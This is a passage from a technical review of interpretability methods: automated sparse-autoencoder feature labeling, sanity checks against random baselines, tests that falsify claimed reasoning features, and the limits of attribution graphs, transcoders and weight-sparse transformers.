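The difference between the two measures makes sense if SAGE mainly makes labels narrower. Generative accuracy resembles the "all" half of the test by Huang and colleagues, because it checks whether things that fit the label activate the feature, but not whether the feature also activates on things the label misses. Suppose a feature activated on every "n't" contraction but was labeled "can't", which is too narrow. Every sentence written from that label would activate the feature, so generative accuracy would be 1. Predictive accuracy would be lower, because the label would miss "won't" and "don't" in the new passages.

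SAGE's own experiments have the same bias. Texts written to fit a hypothesis can show that it is too broad, but a hypothesis that is too narrow will keep passing. Testing several hypotheses in parallel helps somewhat, since a broader one may also pass. SAGE also revises labels according to whether GPT-5's texts activate the feature, and generative accuracy measures nearly the same thing on new texts. Predictive accuracy is a more independent check, so its smaller improvement probably better reflects how much more faithful the labels became.

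The sample was also small. Han and colleagues tested ten randomly chosen features in each layer, so one feature going from complete failure to complete success would raise a layer's generative accuracy by 0.1. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, because generative accuracy rose in all twelve layers and predictive accuracy fell in none.

Starting with more hypotheses raised predictive accuracy only slightly, from 0.648 with five to 0.664 with ten and 0.667 with fifteen. The paper gives the number used in the main experiments as four in one place and ten in another, but judging by these figures, the choice would hardly have changed the scores.

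Repeated correction can also make a label less readable. For one feature in Qwen3-4b, part of SAGE's label covers "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" but excludes "Ingolstadt", "Amsterdam" and "hamster". This may accurately record the experiments, but it is close to a list of tested words, and a reader can't easily use it to predict how the feature will respond to an untested word.

### Training a model to write the labels

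SAGE sends many requests to a large model for every feature, and an autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features. Two methods from 2026 instead train a model to produce a label from the feature's direction **v**. They insert the direction into the model's activations while it reads a fixed prompt asking for an explanation, so the model writes the label without seeing any passages that activate the feature.

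In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 models on Neuronpedia labels, after removing those that fit their examples poorly. They checked how often the trained models' labels for new features agreed with Neuronpedia's. With 12,000 training labels and a strict choice of reference labels, their largest model's labels agreed in 49% of cases at layer 16 and 20% at layer 53. The smallest model's labels agreed in 15% of cases at layer 7 and 4% at layer 22.

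Meng and colleagues warn that agreement with Neuronpedia's labels doesn't show that a label is correct, because those labels are only inferred from examples. If both methods called the feature for "can't" a detector of "n't" contractions, that would count as a success even though the label covers more than that one word. A model trained only to reproduce such labels can't learn that they are too broad.

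*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses real activations to train a model that labels features. The model first learns from Neuronpedia's labels, then writes several candidate labels for each new feature. Another language model writes texts to fit each candidate, and the researchers measure how strongly those texts activate the feature. They train the labeling model to prefer the candidate whose texts activate the feature most over one that sounds plausible but does clearly worse. They then repeat the process with candidates from the improved model.

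Neuronpedia's label for one feature in Gemma-2-9b was about coding syntax and web development, but a text about HTML written from that label gave an activation of 0. SAEExplainer's label was about the Dart programming language and included several Dart files and concepts. A text written from that label gave an activation of 135.5, compared with a maximum of 80.6 in the original examples.

He and colleagues tested two layers in each of three models. SAEExplainer's generative accuracy ranged from 27% to 58%, compared with 16% to 38% for Neuronpedia's default labels. Much of this gap disappears when a stronger model writes the labels by the usual method. In one layer of Gemma-2-9b, the default labels, written by the small model GPT-4o-mini, scored 21%, Claude Sonnet 4.5's scored 40%, and SAEExplainer's scored 46%. Across the six layers, SAEExplainer beat the better of Claude and GPT-5 by 3 to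 9 percentage points. That is still a good result for an explainer as small as Gemma-2-9b, and it held on features the explainer had not seen in training.

The scoring method may encourage long labels, because a candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces, rather than the average. A label that lists five triggers can therefore score highly even if only one of them matters. In the Dart example, the label mentions two files, a class and two programming concepts, and one successful text containing all of them does not show which ones are needed to activate the feature.

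### Good labels for random features

All these methods assume that there is something meaningful to label. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this by building autoencoders that could learn only part of what a normal one learns. They compared normal autoencoders with three versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** The features' directions are random and stay fixed. The encoder can still learn when each feature should be active.
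- **Soft-frozen decoder:** The directions start out random and can move, but must stay within about 37° of where they started.
- **Frozen encoder:** The patterns that activate each feature are random. Only the activation threshold and the directions can change.

GPT-4o-mini wrote labels for 200 features from each autoencoder, basing each label on up to 15 of the passages that activated the feature most strongly. It then used each label to sort 100 passages, half of which activated the feature and half of which were random ones that did not. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5. In the paper's main comparison, normal autoencoders scored 0.90 and the baseline 0.87.

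The soft-frozen baseline, which came so close, has features that are only partly random, because an angle of 37° leaves room for learning and the encoder can learn freely. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7, so what the encoder learns clearly matters for the score. But even that 30% is troubling, because those features respond to patterns that were fixed by chance before training. The labels for features in these restricted autoencoders included sensible concepts such as measurements, deadlines and words for kindness.

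This is probably because the 15 strongest passages for almost any direction have something in common, and a language model is good at finding it. The label then has to separate such passages only from random text, which is easy even for a label that is much too broad, as the rain example showed. Korznikov and colleagues did not repeat the test with near misses, so it is unclear whether trained features would then have a larger lead.

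A score of 0.90 is therefore less impressive than it looks, as was the parenthesis checker's 72% when compared with the score of a constant guess. The score measures how well a label describes when a feature is active, and it can be high whether or not the model uses that feature. The remaining difference of 0.03 is also hard to interpret because it comes from a single run. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited other common measures of autoencoder quality and found two unreliable at their standard settings and the rest noisier than researchers had assumed.

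Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Real activations may behave differently. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders rather than an argument against using them. They recommend that anyone proposing a new type of autoencoder show that it clearly beats the frozen versions.

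Better labels can't solve this problem, because a label can accurately describe a meaningless feature. A researcher also needs evidence that the feature affects the model's output. Liu and Deng look for this evidence in the weights by calculating which tokens a feature's direction makes more likely. In two Gemma-2 models, about a quarter of the features promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust". They then set individual features to zero in Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8B and measured the change in the logit of the token that each feature promoted most. In 88–100% of pairs, the change was larger than for a comparison feature of matched size that was active at the same position.

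Liu and Deng found that in Llama-3.1-8B, features in early layers tend to respond to particular input tokens, while those in late layers tend to make particular output tokens more likely. A label based on the passages that activate a feature therefore suits early features better than late ones. The same applies to more ambitious labels, such as those of features said to detect reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) set out to refute these labels in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*.

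## Features said to detect reasoning

Many recent language models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Several research groups have used sparse autoencoders to look for features that represent this reasoning. In its strongest form, their hypothesis is that such a feature is far more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, and that steering it (adding its direction to the model's activations while the model writes) changes how the model reasons. Such a change would be causal evidence for the feature's label, which passages that activate the feature cannot provide on their own.

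Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, started from words typical of human reasoning and looked for features active on them. Amplifying these features raised scores on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2% and made the model's written reasoning 20.5% longer. They also compared models and found the features only in those with reasoning capabilities. Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, swapped features from Pythia models solving maths problems with a chain of thought into runs without a chain of thought.

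*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) selects features by their effects instead. The method keeps only features that make a reasoning strategy's keywords more likely, which eliminates over 99% of features. It then ranks the remaining features by how well they control the model's strategy. Steering could move a model from a wrong reasoning path to a correct one, and accuracy rose by 7 percentage points.

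Such results show that a feature affects the output, but not that it represents reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that only makes the word "wait" more likely. A model that has just written "wait" may go back and check its work, so steering this feature could lengthen the reasoning and even improve the answers. The paper cites earlier work that substantially raised a model's accuracy on competition mathematics by inserting "wait" where the model would have stopped thinking.

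The same study is also titled *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* and appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference. Two of its four authors, Ma and Sojoudi, had also worked on the labels made of separate components.

### Choosing 100 candidates

The team set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature:

- **Reasoning specificity:** The feature is reliably active on reasoning in many domains and much less active on other text.
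- **Non-spurious correlation:** It is not active on text without reasoning just because the text contains phrases such as "therefore".
- **Semantic invariance:** It stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in other words or another style.

They used the first criterion to choose candidates. They took 1,000 texts from a collection of worked reasoning, either on hard maths problems or on general questions, and 1,000 ordinary texts, mostly from the web. For each text, they recorded the feature's highest activation on any token. They then ranked the features by Cohen's *d*, which measures the difference between two averages relative to the spread of the values:

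*d* = (mean on reasoning texts − mean on ordinary texts) / *s*

*s* = √(((*n*₁ − 1)*s*₁² + (*n*₂ − 1)*s*₂²) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ − 2))

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of reasoning and ordinary texts, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the activations in the two groups. Suppose a feature averages 6 on reasoning texts and 4 on ordinary ones, with standard deviations of 3 and 2. With 1,000 texts in each group, *s* is 2.55 and *d* is 2/2.55, or 0.78.

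The team kept the 100 features with the highest *d* for each combination of model, layer and reasoning collection. The average *d* of these candidates ranged from about 0.6 to 1.0. These are medium to large effects by convention, but smaller than "far more active" suggests. In one layer of Gemma-3-4B, a set of candidates with an average *d* of 0.83 was more active on a random reasoning text than on a random ordinary one only about two thirds of the time.

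The candidate features also depended heavily on which collection of texts was used. In six layers of two Gemma-3 models, only 11 to 32 of the 100 features chosen with maths problems were also among the 100 chosen with general questions. A feature for reasoning in general should be in both lists. The team may also have missed some features because they cut every text to 64 tokens, which left little chance of a high rank for a feature that responds to an argument over a longer passage.

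### A few words in ordinary text

To test the second criterion, the team found the tokens on which each candidate was most active and inserted a few of them into ordinary texts. They tried eight ways, such as putting three tokens at the beginning, scattering them through the text, or adding a three-token phrase. They calculated *d* again, between the altered and unaltered texts, and kept the strongest of the eight results. A *d* of at least 0.8 counted as a large effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.2 as small, if the difference was statistically significant.

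Ma and colleagues report that 45% to 90% of the candidates responded to the injected tokens across 22 configurations. Some results in their appendices fall slightly outside this range, as low as 43% in two configurations with Gemma-2 models and as high as 96% when they ranked the candidates by another measure. The table shows three of the models.

| Model | Reasoning texts | Large effect | Medium | Small | No clear effect |
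|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths | 37% | 18% | 28% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General questions | 26% | 17% | 24% | 33% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Maths | 8% | 9% | 29% | 54% |
| Gemma-2-9B | General questions | 6% | 4% | 33% | 57% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Maths | 2% | 18% | 36% | 44% |
| Gemma-2-2B | General questions | 1% | 7% | 35% | 57% |

The overall percentages combine very different results. In the Gemma-2 models, most features that responded did so weakly, which shows only that the words contribute something to the activation. In layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B, 59 of 100 candidates showed a large effect.

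A strong average response can be misleading. In one layer of Gemma-3-12B, injecting a few tokens into ordinary text raised the candidate features' mean activation from 417 to 550, closing 94% of the gap to the 558 measured on reasoning text. The median rose only from 26 to 69, closing 36% of the gap to 144. A minority of very large activations probably accounts for much of the rise in the mean.

### Counterexamples in both directions

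Candidates that showed no clear effect went on to a second test, with at most 20 from each configuration. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, proposed what pattern each feature might detect, based on the tokens and passages that activated it. It then wrote five texts with the pattern but no reasoning, and five with reasoning but without the pattern.

A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature to more than half the highest value on the reasoning texts. A text with reasoning counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that value. The process ended when Gemini had found three of each, or after ten rounds. For three quarters of the features, two rounds were enough.

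Feature 1123 in layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B, for example, was highly active on a solution that begins "Initially, I need to examine the provided numbers" and works out how many stickers Jane has left.

- **False positive:** A text that begins "To serve the colony effectively, I first comprehensively filtered the water supply" strongly activated the feature. It describes chores and contains no problem to solve.
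- **False negative:** A paraphrase of the sticker solution did not activate it. The paraphrase explains that "Jane starts with 7 and gives away 4", so one has to subtract.

According to Gemini's analysis, the feature detects first-person accounts that contain adverbs such as "effectively" and sequence words such as "first", whether the accounts describe thinking or a practical task such as stocking a break room.

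None of the 313 features that Gemini analysed met the criteria. The main experiments in the preprint covered 196 of them, and an appendix to the ICML version added 117 from the three models in the table. Gemini classified 277 of the 313 as false leads with high confidence, which meant that it had repeatedly produced valid counterexamples.

This test is very strict. Gemini could make up to 50 attempts in each direction and needed only three successes, so a feature that detected reasoning well but imperfectly would also fail. Gemini also proposed the hypotheses, wrote the counterexamples and gave the verdicts, although the researchers measured the activations themselves and reviewed the texts by hand.

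Some of the false positives are debatable. The researchers count deliberate planning as a kind of reasoning, yet one text said to contain no reasoning describes the writer's plan to review a novel by first identifying its author's objectives and then considering its themes. The water supply example is a clearer false positive.

The team also steered three candidates in Gemma-3-12B. According to the preprint, accuracy on a mathematics competition stayed at 26.7% with one feature and fell to 20.0% and 10.0% with the others. On a set of difficult science questions, it fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. The preprint calls these changes minimal or slight, but 13.6% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The researchers added each feature's direction at twice its highest activation, which may simply have disrupted the model's output. The experiment is therefore weak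 evidence against the gains that Galichin and colleagues reported, especially because it covered only three features in one layer.

### Why sparsity may favour "wait"

Ma and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why sparse autoencoders might find cues instead of reasoning. A word such as "wait" is much the same each time it occurs, so a single feature can represent it. The content of reasoning differs from problem to problem, and representing it might require many features at once. Training penalizes sparse autoencoders for using many features, so they tend to capture the cue rather than the content.

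In the mathematical version, an activation is the sum of a cue and varied content. The cue always lies along one direction, and the content is spread evenly over many others. If the penalty applies to the total strength of the active features, the best code subtracts a fixed amount from each strength, or sets the strength to zero if it is smaller than that amount.

Suppose the cue has a strength of 1 and the code subtracts 0.3, leaving 0.7. The varied content has the same overall size but is spread over 100 directions, with a typical strength of 0.1 in each. Only about one in 370 of these strengths exceeds 0.3. The code keeps 49% of the cue's squared size and, on average, about 0.04% of the content's.

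Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the strongest features have a similar problem. An autoencoder that keeps 10 features recovers, on average, at most 17% of content spread over 1,000 directions.

The proofs assume that all these directions are at right angles to one another and that the autoencoder already has a feature for each of them. Real autoencoders have to learn their features, and the proofs do not cover training. The assumption that the content is evenly spread matters even more, because if a model used the same direction every time it subtracted, a sparse autoencoder could keep that direction as easily as the one for "wait". The argument therefore explains how cue features could arise, but whether the content of reasoning is so spread out remains an empirical question.

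### What the test leaves open

The results are good evidence against the common inference that a feature represents reasoning because it is more active on reasoning texts. But they concern one feature at a time, and a model might represent a deduction through a combination of features, none of which would pass the test alone. The researchers acknowledge this and add that some features may respond both to a cue and to the reasoning that accompanies it. The strict definition would exclude such features.

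The tests also measured activations while a model read text it was given, so they don't show which features matter when a model works out an answer that isn't in the text. They don't cover features selected by their effect on the output, either. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* selects features this way, and its main claim is that they can control a model's strategy.

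Ma and colleagues narrowed their conclusion between versions. In the January 2026 preprint, they reported that 59% to 94% of candidate features responded to injected tokens across 20 configurations, and concluded that such features "primarily capture linguistic correlates of reasoning rather than the underlying reasoning computations". In the ICML abstract, they limited the conclusion to the settings they studied, where sparse autoencoders "can favor" simple correlates of reasoning. They also left out the statement that no analysed feature had met their criteria for genuine reasoning.

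The ICML abstract also describes a stricter test than the preprint. The preprint defined false negatives as reasoning texts that avoid the suspected pattern, whereas the abstract specifies paraphrases of texts that had strongly activated the feature. A paraphrase is better evidence because it keeps the content roughly the same, so the change in wording is the likely reason for the lower activation.

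### When to withdraw a claim and when to narrow it

A proposal from 2026 helps to decide how far a researcher should retreat after a failed test. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, argues that researchers should compare every intervention on a variable with a control that is as similar as possible but contains no information about that variable:

specificity = effect of the intervention − effect of the matched control

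He developed this standard to study whether models draw on the real cause of an answer when they explain it afterwards. He gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The sentence made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert.

In one model, a direction in the activations predicted almost perfectly which option the expert had supposedly chosen, and editing the activations along it changed how the model began its explanation. A random direction with similar geometry had a smaller effect. But when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels and fitted a direction by the same procedure, that direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the original effect.

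Under his rule, the control must account for less than half of the effect, even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. The effect must be distinguishable from zero, and the control's effect must be close to zero. A result that meets these criteria can still have another explanation, for instance if the two interventions changed the activations by different amounts. If the result fails, the experiment has not established the claim, but the claim could still be true because the variable might act through some other route.

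A suitable control for steering might be a feature that promotes the same words, or one that the same selection procedure finds after someone shuffles which texts count as reasoning. If such a control raised benchmark scores by 1.5%, compared with the 2.2% that Galichin and colleagues found, it would account for 68% of the effect. The researchers should stop citing the gain as evidence that their feature represents reasoning, but they could still claim that steering it improves scores.

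The same kind of control would improve the token-injection test. The researchers compared the altered texts with unaltered ones, so part of the response may come from inserting any out-of-place words. Injecting three unrelated tokens instead would show how much. Until someone runs that comparison, a small response justifies narrowing a label to say that certain words may contribute to the activation, but not calling the feature a word detector.

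Counterexamples require a larger revision, because they contradict the label instead of merely failing to support it. If a feature detects reasoning regardless of style, it should be active on the paraphrased sticker solution and inactive on the account of the water supply. For feature 1123, researchers should withdraw the label "reasoning" and test the narrower one about first-person accounts on new texts. If a feature had false negatives but no convincing false positives, they would only need to narrow the label, for example to "reasoning in the first person".

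## Substitute models for tracing circuits, and their error terms

A model may reason with combinations of features, so researchers also study how features work together. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced Anthropic's method for this, which explains one answer at a time. Researchers replace the language model's MLPs with a more readable substitute, then graph how the substitute's features lead from the prompt to the answer.

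The substitute is a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP's output from its input, using only a few features at a time. In Anthropic's version, a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Training penalises both prediction errors and the use of many features. The attention heads stay as they are.

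The team trained such substitutes for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest substitute had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

One of the published examples explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. The graph shows two main routes from the numbers to the answer:

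- **Last digit:** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which in turn supports answers ending in 5.
- **Rough size:** Features for a number around 30 and a number around 59 lead to features for a sum of about 92.

Neither route gives the answer by itself, but 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is a necessary intermediate step. Before its threshold, a feature's activation is a sum of one contribution from each number, so

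*f*(1 + 4) + *f*(2 + 3) = *f*(1 + 3) + *f*(2 + 4)

where *f* is the activation before the threshold. If a feature is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also be active on a sum of 4 or 6. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore can't work directly from the two numbers and needs features for particular combinations in between.

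The team had to correct some of its own labels in this example. They had mistaken the feature for "6 plus 9" for one that represents sums ending in 5, based on the passages that activated it. They noticed such mistakes because they could plot each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Most of what a language model does has no such complete list of inputs, and the team expects labels there to be considerably less accurate.

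The researchers then tested the graph by reversing the sign of groups of features in Claude itself. Reversing the features for a final 6 weakened the features for a sum ending in 5 but hardly changed those for the rough size. Claude answered 98, as expected if it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit. But when they suppressed the features for a final 9, Claude answered 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The results support the claim that the two routes are separate, but the graph didn't predict the exact wrong answers.

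### Making the graph match the model

The substitute is too inaccurate to explain an answer without a correction. In the 18-layer model, the version with the best substitute had the same most likely next token as the original in only 50% of cases. The team had left out easy tokens, on which the original model was at least 80% confident, and tokens it predicted incorrectly. Small errors also build up from layer to layer.

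Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt. At every layer and token position, they measure what the substitute gets wrong and add it back:

MLP output = sum of the features' contributions + error term

They also fix the attention patterns and the LayerNorm divisors at the values the model computed on that prompt. Each feature's activation before its threshold is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. The attribution graph shows these contributions as connections.

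On that prompt, the corrected version exactly matches the model's output and all of its activations at the replaced layers. Arithmetic guarantees this match, however bad the substitute is. For example, if an MLP outputs 10 and the substitute predicts 8.5, the error term is 1.5, which brings the total to 10. If a small change to the prompt lowers the MLP's output to 6 and the substitute's prediction to 7.5, adding the old error term gives 9 instead of 6.

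In the induction experiments, Redwood Research replaced the error term with one from an unrelated passage, so the score fell if the error mattered. Anthropic's graphs keep the real error term, so researchers need other measures to find out how much the error contributes to the output.

### How much the error terms carry

In the graph, an error term is a node that influences other nodes but has no inputs, so a researcher who traces the answer back to one can't go any further. The team calculates two scores from the graph. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens rather than error terms. The stricter replacement score measures how much of the influence on the answer a researcher can trace back to the prompt rather than to an error term.

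For a prompt that the small model completes with "telephone", the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. These scores are consistent, because if 80% of the influence is traceable at each step, only 64% (0.8 × 0.8) is traceable over two steps. With an ordinary transcoder at each layer, completeness was nearly as high (0.78), but the replacement score was only 0.37. Paths tend to be longer with separate transcoders, so they have more chances to run into an error.

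Even the features that are present make a graph too large to read, so the team removes the least influential nodes and counts them as errors. For another prompt, an acronym, they published graphs of four sizes:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The default setting gives the graph with 55 nodes. The published diagrams are simpler still, because the team groups similar features by hand and leaves out those it considers uninteresting, such as features for "this is a maths problem". The team deliberately did not measure how much of the answer these simplified diagrams explain, so the scores apply to the graphs but not to the diagrams that most readers will remember.

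Error terms sometimes make up so much of a graph that researchers can't use it to explain the model's behavior. In one case, someone used scrambled capitals and misspellings to ask Claude for malware, and Claude refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

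### What fixed attention hides

The completeness score doesn't count everything the graph leaves out. Because the team fixes the attention patterns, the graph shows which information moves between positions but not why the model moved it. When a passage contains "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph shows that Claude predicts "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. It leaves out the induction step, in which the model matches the two occurrences of "Aunt".

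The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. According to the graph, Claude answered "B" because a feature was active on the option labelled B. The graph didn't show how Claude determined that 1945 was the right year. The team found many such cases and considered the graphs essentially useless for them.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen, et al., 2025) extended the graphs a few months later by explaining an attention pattern through pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. This addresses the most obvious gap, but the explanations are often still complicated because the computation may be spread across several heads.

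The graphs also omit inactive features, which sometimes matter because something has suppressed them. For example, Claude has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. To explain why Claude answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that the features for being unable to answer would otherwise have been active. The team found this by comparing a prompt about Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

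### Testing the connections

A graph describes the corrected substitute, so the team had to check whether the original model works the same way. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features in the original model. The rank correlation between the influence shown in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. The graph is a good but far from perfect guide to which features influence each other.

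A stricter test compares how the model and the corrected substitute respond to the same change. One layer after the change, the two responses had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions). After several layers, the responses differed much more, especially in size. Larger substitutes, which imitate the MLPs more accurately, did slightly worse on direction and considerably worse on size.

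Some of the evidence from individual examples is weaker than it looks. With attention fixed, an intervention on one feature will almost certainly affect the features it connects to directly, because the connection was calculated from the same weights. Only the effects further along the chain really test the graph. The team also usually changed groups of features together, tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Setting features to zero was often not enough to change the answer, so the team used negative values instead. They suspect this was necessary because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

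These tests also keep the attention patterns fixed. They can't reveal whether a feature has its main effect by changing where the model attends.

### Error terms in sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues had already used error terms in circuits in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They applied sparse autoencoders to activations throughout a language model, wrote each activation as a sum of features plus an error term, and treated both the features and the error terms as possible parts of a circuit.

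Unlike Anthropic's substitute, the autoencoders leave the original MLPs to turn one set of activations into the next. The error term also changes with the input, so the sum is exact on every prompt, not just one. An error term in these circuits stands for the part of an activation that no feature describes, whereas in an attribution graph it stands for the part of an MLP's output that the substitute failed to reproduce.

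Features in different layers are connected through nonlinear MLPs, so researchers have to approximate how one feature affects another. Transcoders remove this difficulty by replacing the MLPs. But Olah (2025) points out in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that researchers were then modelling the computation, not only what the activations represent. A poor set of features for an activation may be hard to use, but a substitute for a computation can mislead researchers by getting the right output in a different way from the original model.

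### The right output by the wrong mechanism

Olah, a co-author of the work on circuit tracing, demonstrated the problem with a network that does nothing except take the absolute value of each input. It uses two ReLUs per input:

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

When he trained a transcoder to imitate this network on random inputs, the transcoder learned almost exactly these features. He then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with a 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature for this input, although the network processes it like any other.

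Sparsity explains why. The faithful solution needs three active features for the repeated input, one for each 1, whereas a special feature can produce the whole output by itself. With numbers chosen for illustration, its activation might be

ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2)

On the repeated input this is 3 − 2 = 1, and the feature adds 1 to each of the first three outputs. These outputs are correct, so the error term would be zero. The special feature became more likely as the input was repeated more often and as the penalty on active features increased.

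If the first input rises from 1 to 1.1, the network's first three outputs become (1.1, 1, 1). The substitute model's outputs become (1.1, 1.1, 1.1), because its special feature's activation also rises to 1.1 and affects all three.

Olah's remedy is to train the transcoder to match these responses as well as the outputs. The table of all responses, with one derivative for each pair of an input and an output, is the Jacobian, *J*. Comparing entire Jacobians would be slow, so he nudges the input in random directions *v* and adds a penalty proportional to the average of

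‖*J*(network)*v* − *J*(transcoder)*v*‖²

In the toy experiment, this removed the special feature, although some of the remaining features were slightly inaccurate. Olah calls the work very preliminary. He also notes that a transcoder could achieve a misleadingly good match by learning features that are barely active but respond strongly to small changes. A perfect match may not be desirable in a real model, because its neurons often represent several things at once. Some of the small derivatives are therefore side effects that an explanation should ignore.

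### When a substitute skips a step

A cross-layer transcoder can also misrepresent a circuit because its features can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) tests this on a small model that evaluates logical expressions and whose true circuit is known. The transcoder could replace a multi-step circuit with a sum of single-step circuits, which behaved like the model but lacked its intermediate steps.

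Penalizing active features can favor an unfaithful substitute. Suppose a model's first MLP computes "A and B", and its second combines the result with C. When A, B and C are all true, a faithful substitute needs two active features, one at each layer. An unfaithful substitute could instead have a first-layer feature for "A and B and C" that produces the outputs of both MLPs, and another for "A and B but not C" that produces only the first MLP's output. It never needs more than one active feature, so it gets a lower penalty for the same accuracy.

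The graph would then show the answer coming directly from A, B and C, as if nothing in between mattered. A researcher could expose this error by blocking the result "A and B" between the two MLPs, which would change the model's answer.

Ameisen and colleagues had described a similar risk in their own work. When a model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders show a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version collapses them into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is much easier to read, which is one of the method's main attractions. But it can't show how features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other in the longer graph, so it is less faithful if the model really works that way.

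### Changing the model instead

Another approach avoids the need for a substitute by training a new model that is easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

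They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They ablated everything outside the circuit by fixing it at its average over the training data. At the same loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller on average than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

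These tests show that the circuits are sufficient for the tasks. To check that they are also necessary, the team removed the circuits and left the rest of the model intact, and performance dropped severely. The sufficiency test is somewhat harder to pass than the one for the name circuit in GPT-2 small, because the researchers there averaged over sentences from the same task, which preserved more information about it.

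The smallest example is a circuit that closes a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its main components have only 41 connections in total, including those outside the circuit, so the team thinks the circuit might be understandable without looking at a particular task.

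### A circuit that predicted mistakes

Another circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a later head detects a nested list when the average is high enough. This method is weak because extra tokens dilute the average. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than a single bracket among 10.

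The team therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and that unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment would make it close a simple list with too many. Both predictions were correct. They ran the long-list test on the whole model, not just the circuit, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Because these inputs were new, the correct predictions are better evidence for the explanation than a low loss on the original task.

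The components of this circuit are less isolated than those of the circuit for quotation marks. The six main components have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the components left out of the short account have another 1,217. The team was less confident about a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. The team chose all three circuits because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day of work, including removing unnecessary parts by hand.

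### The cost, and doubts about the circuits

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

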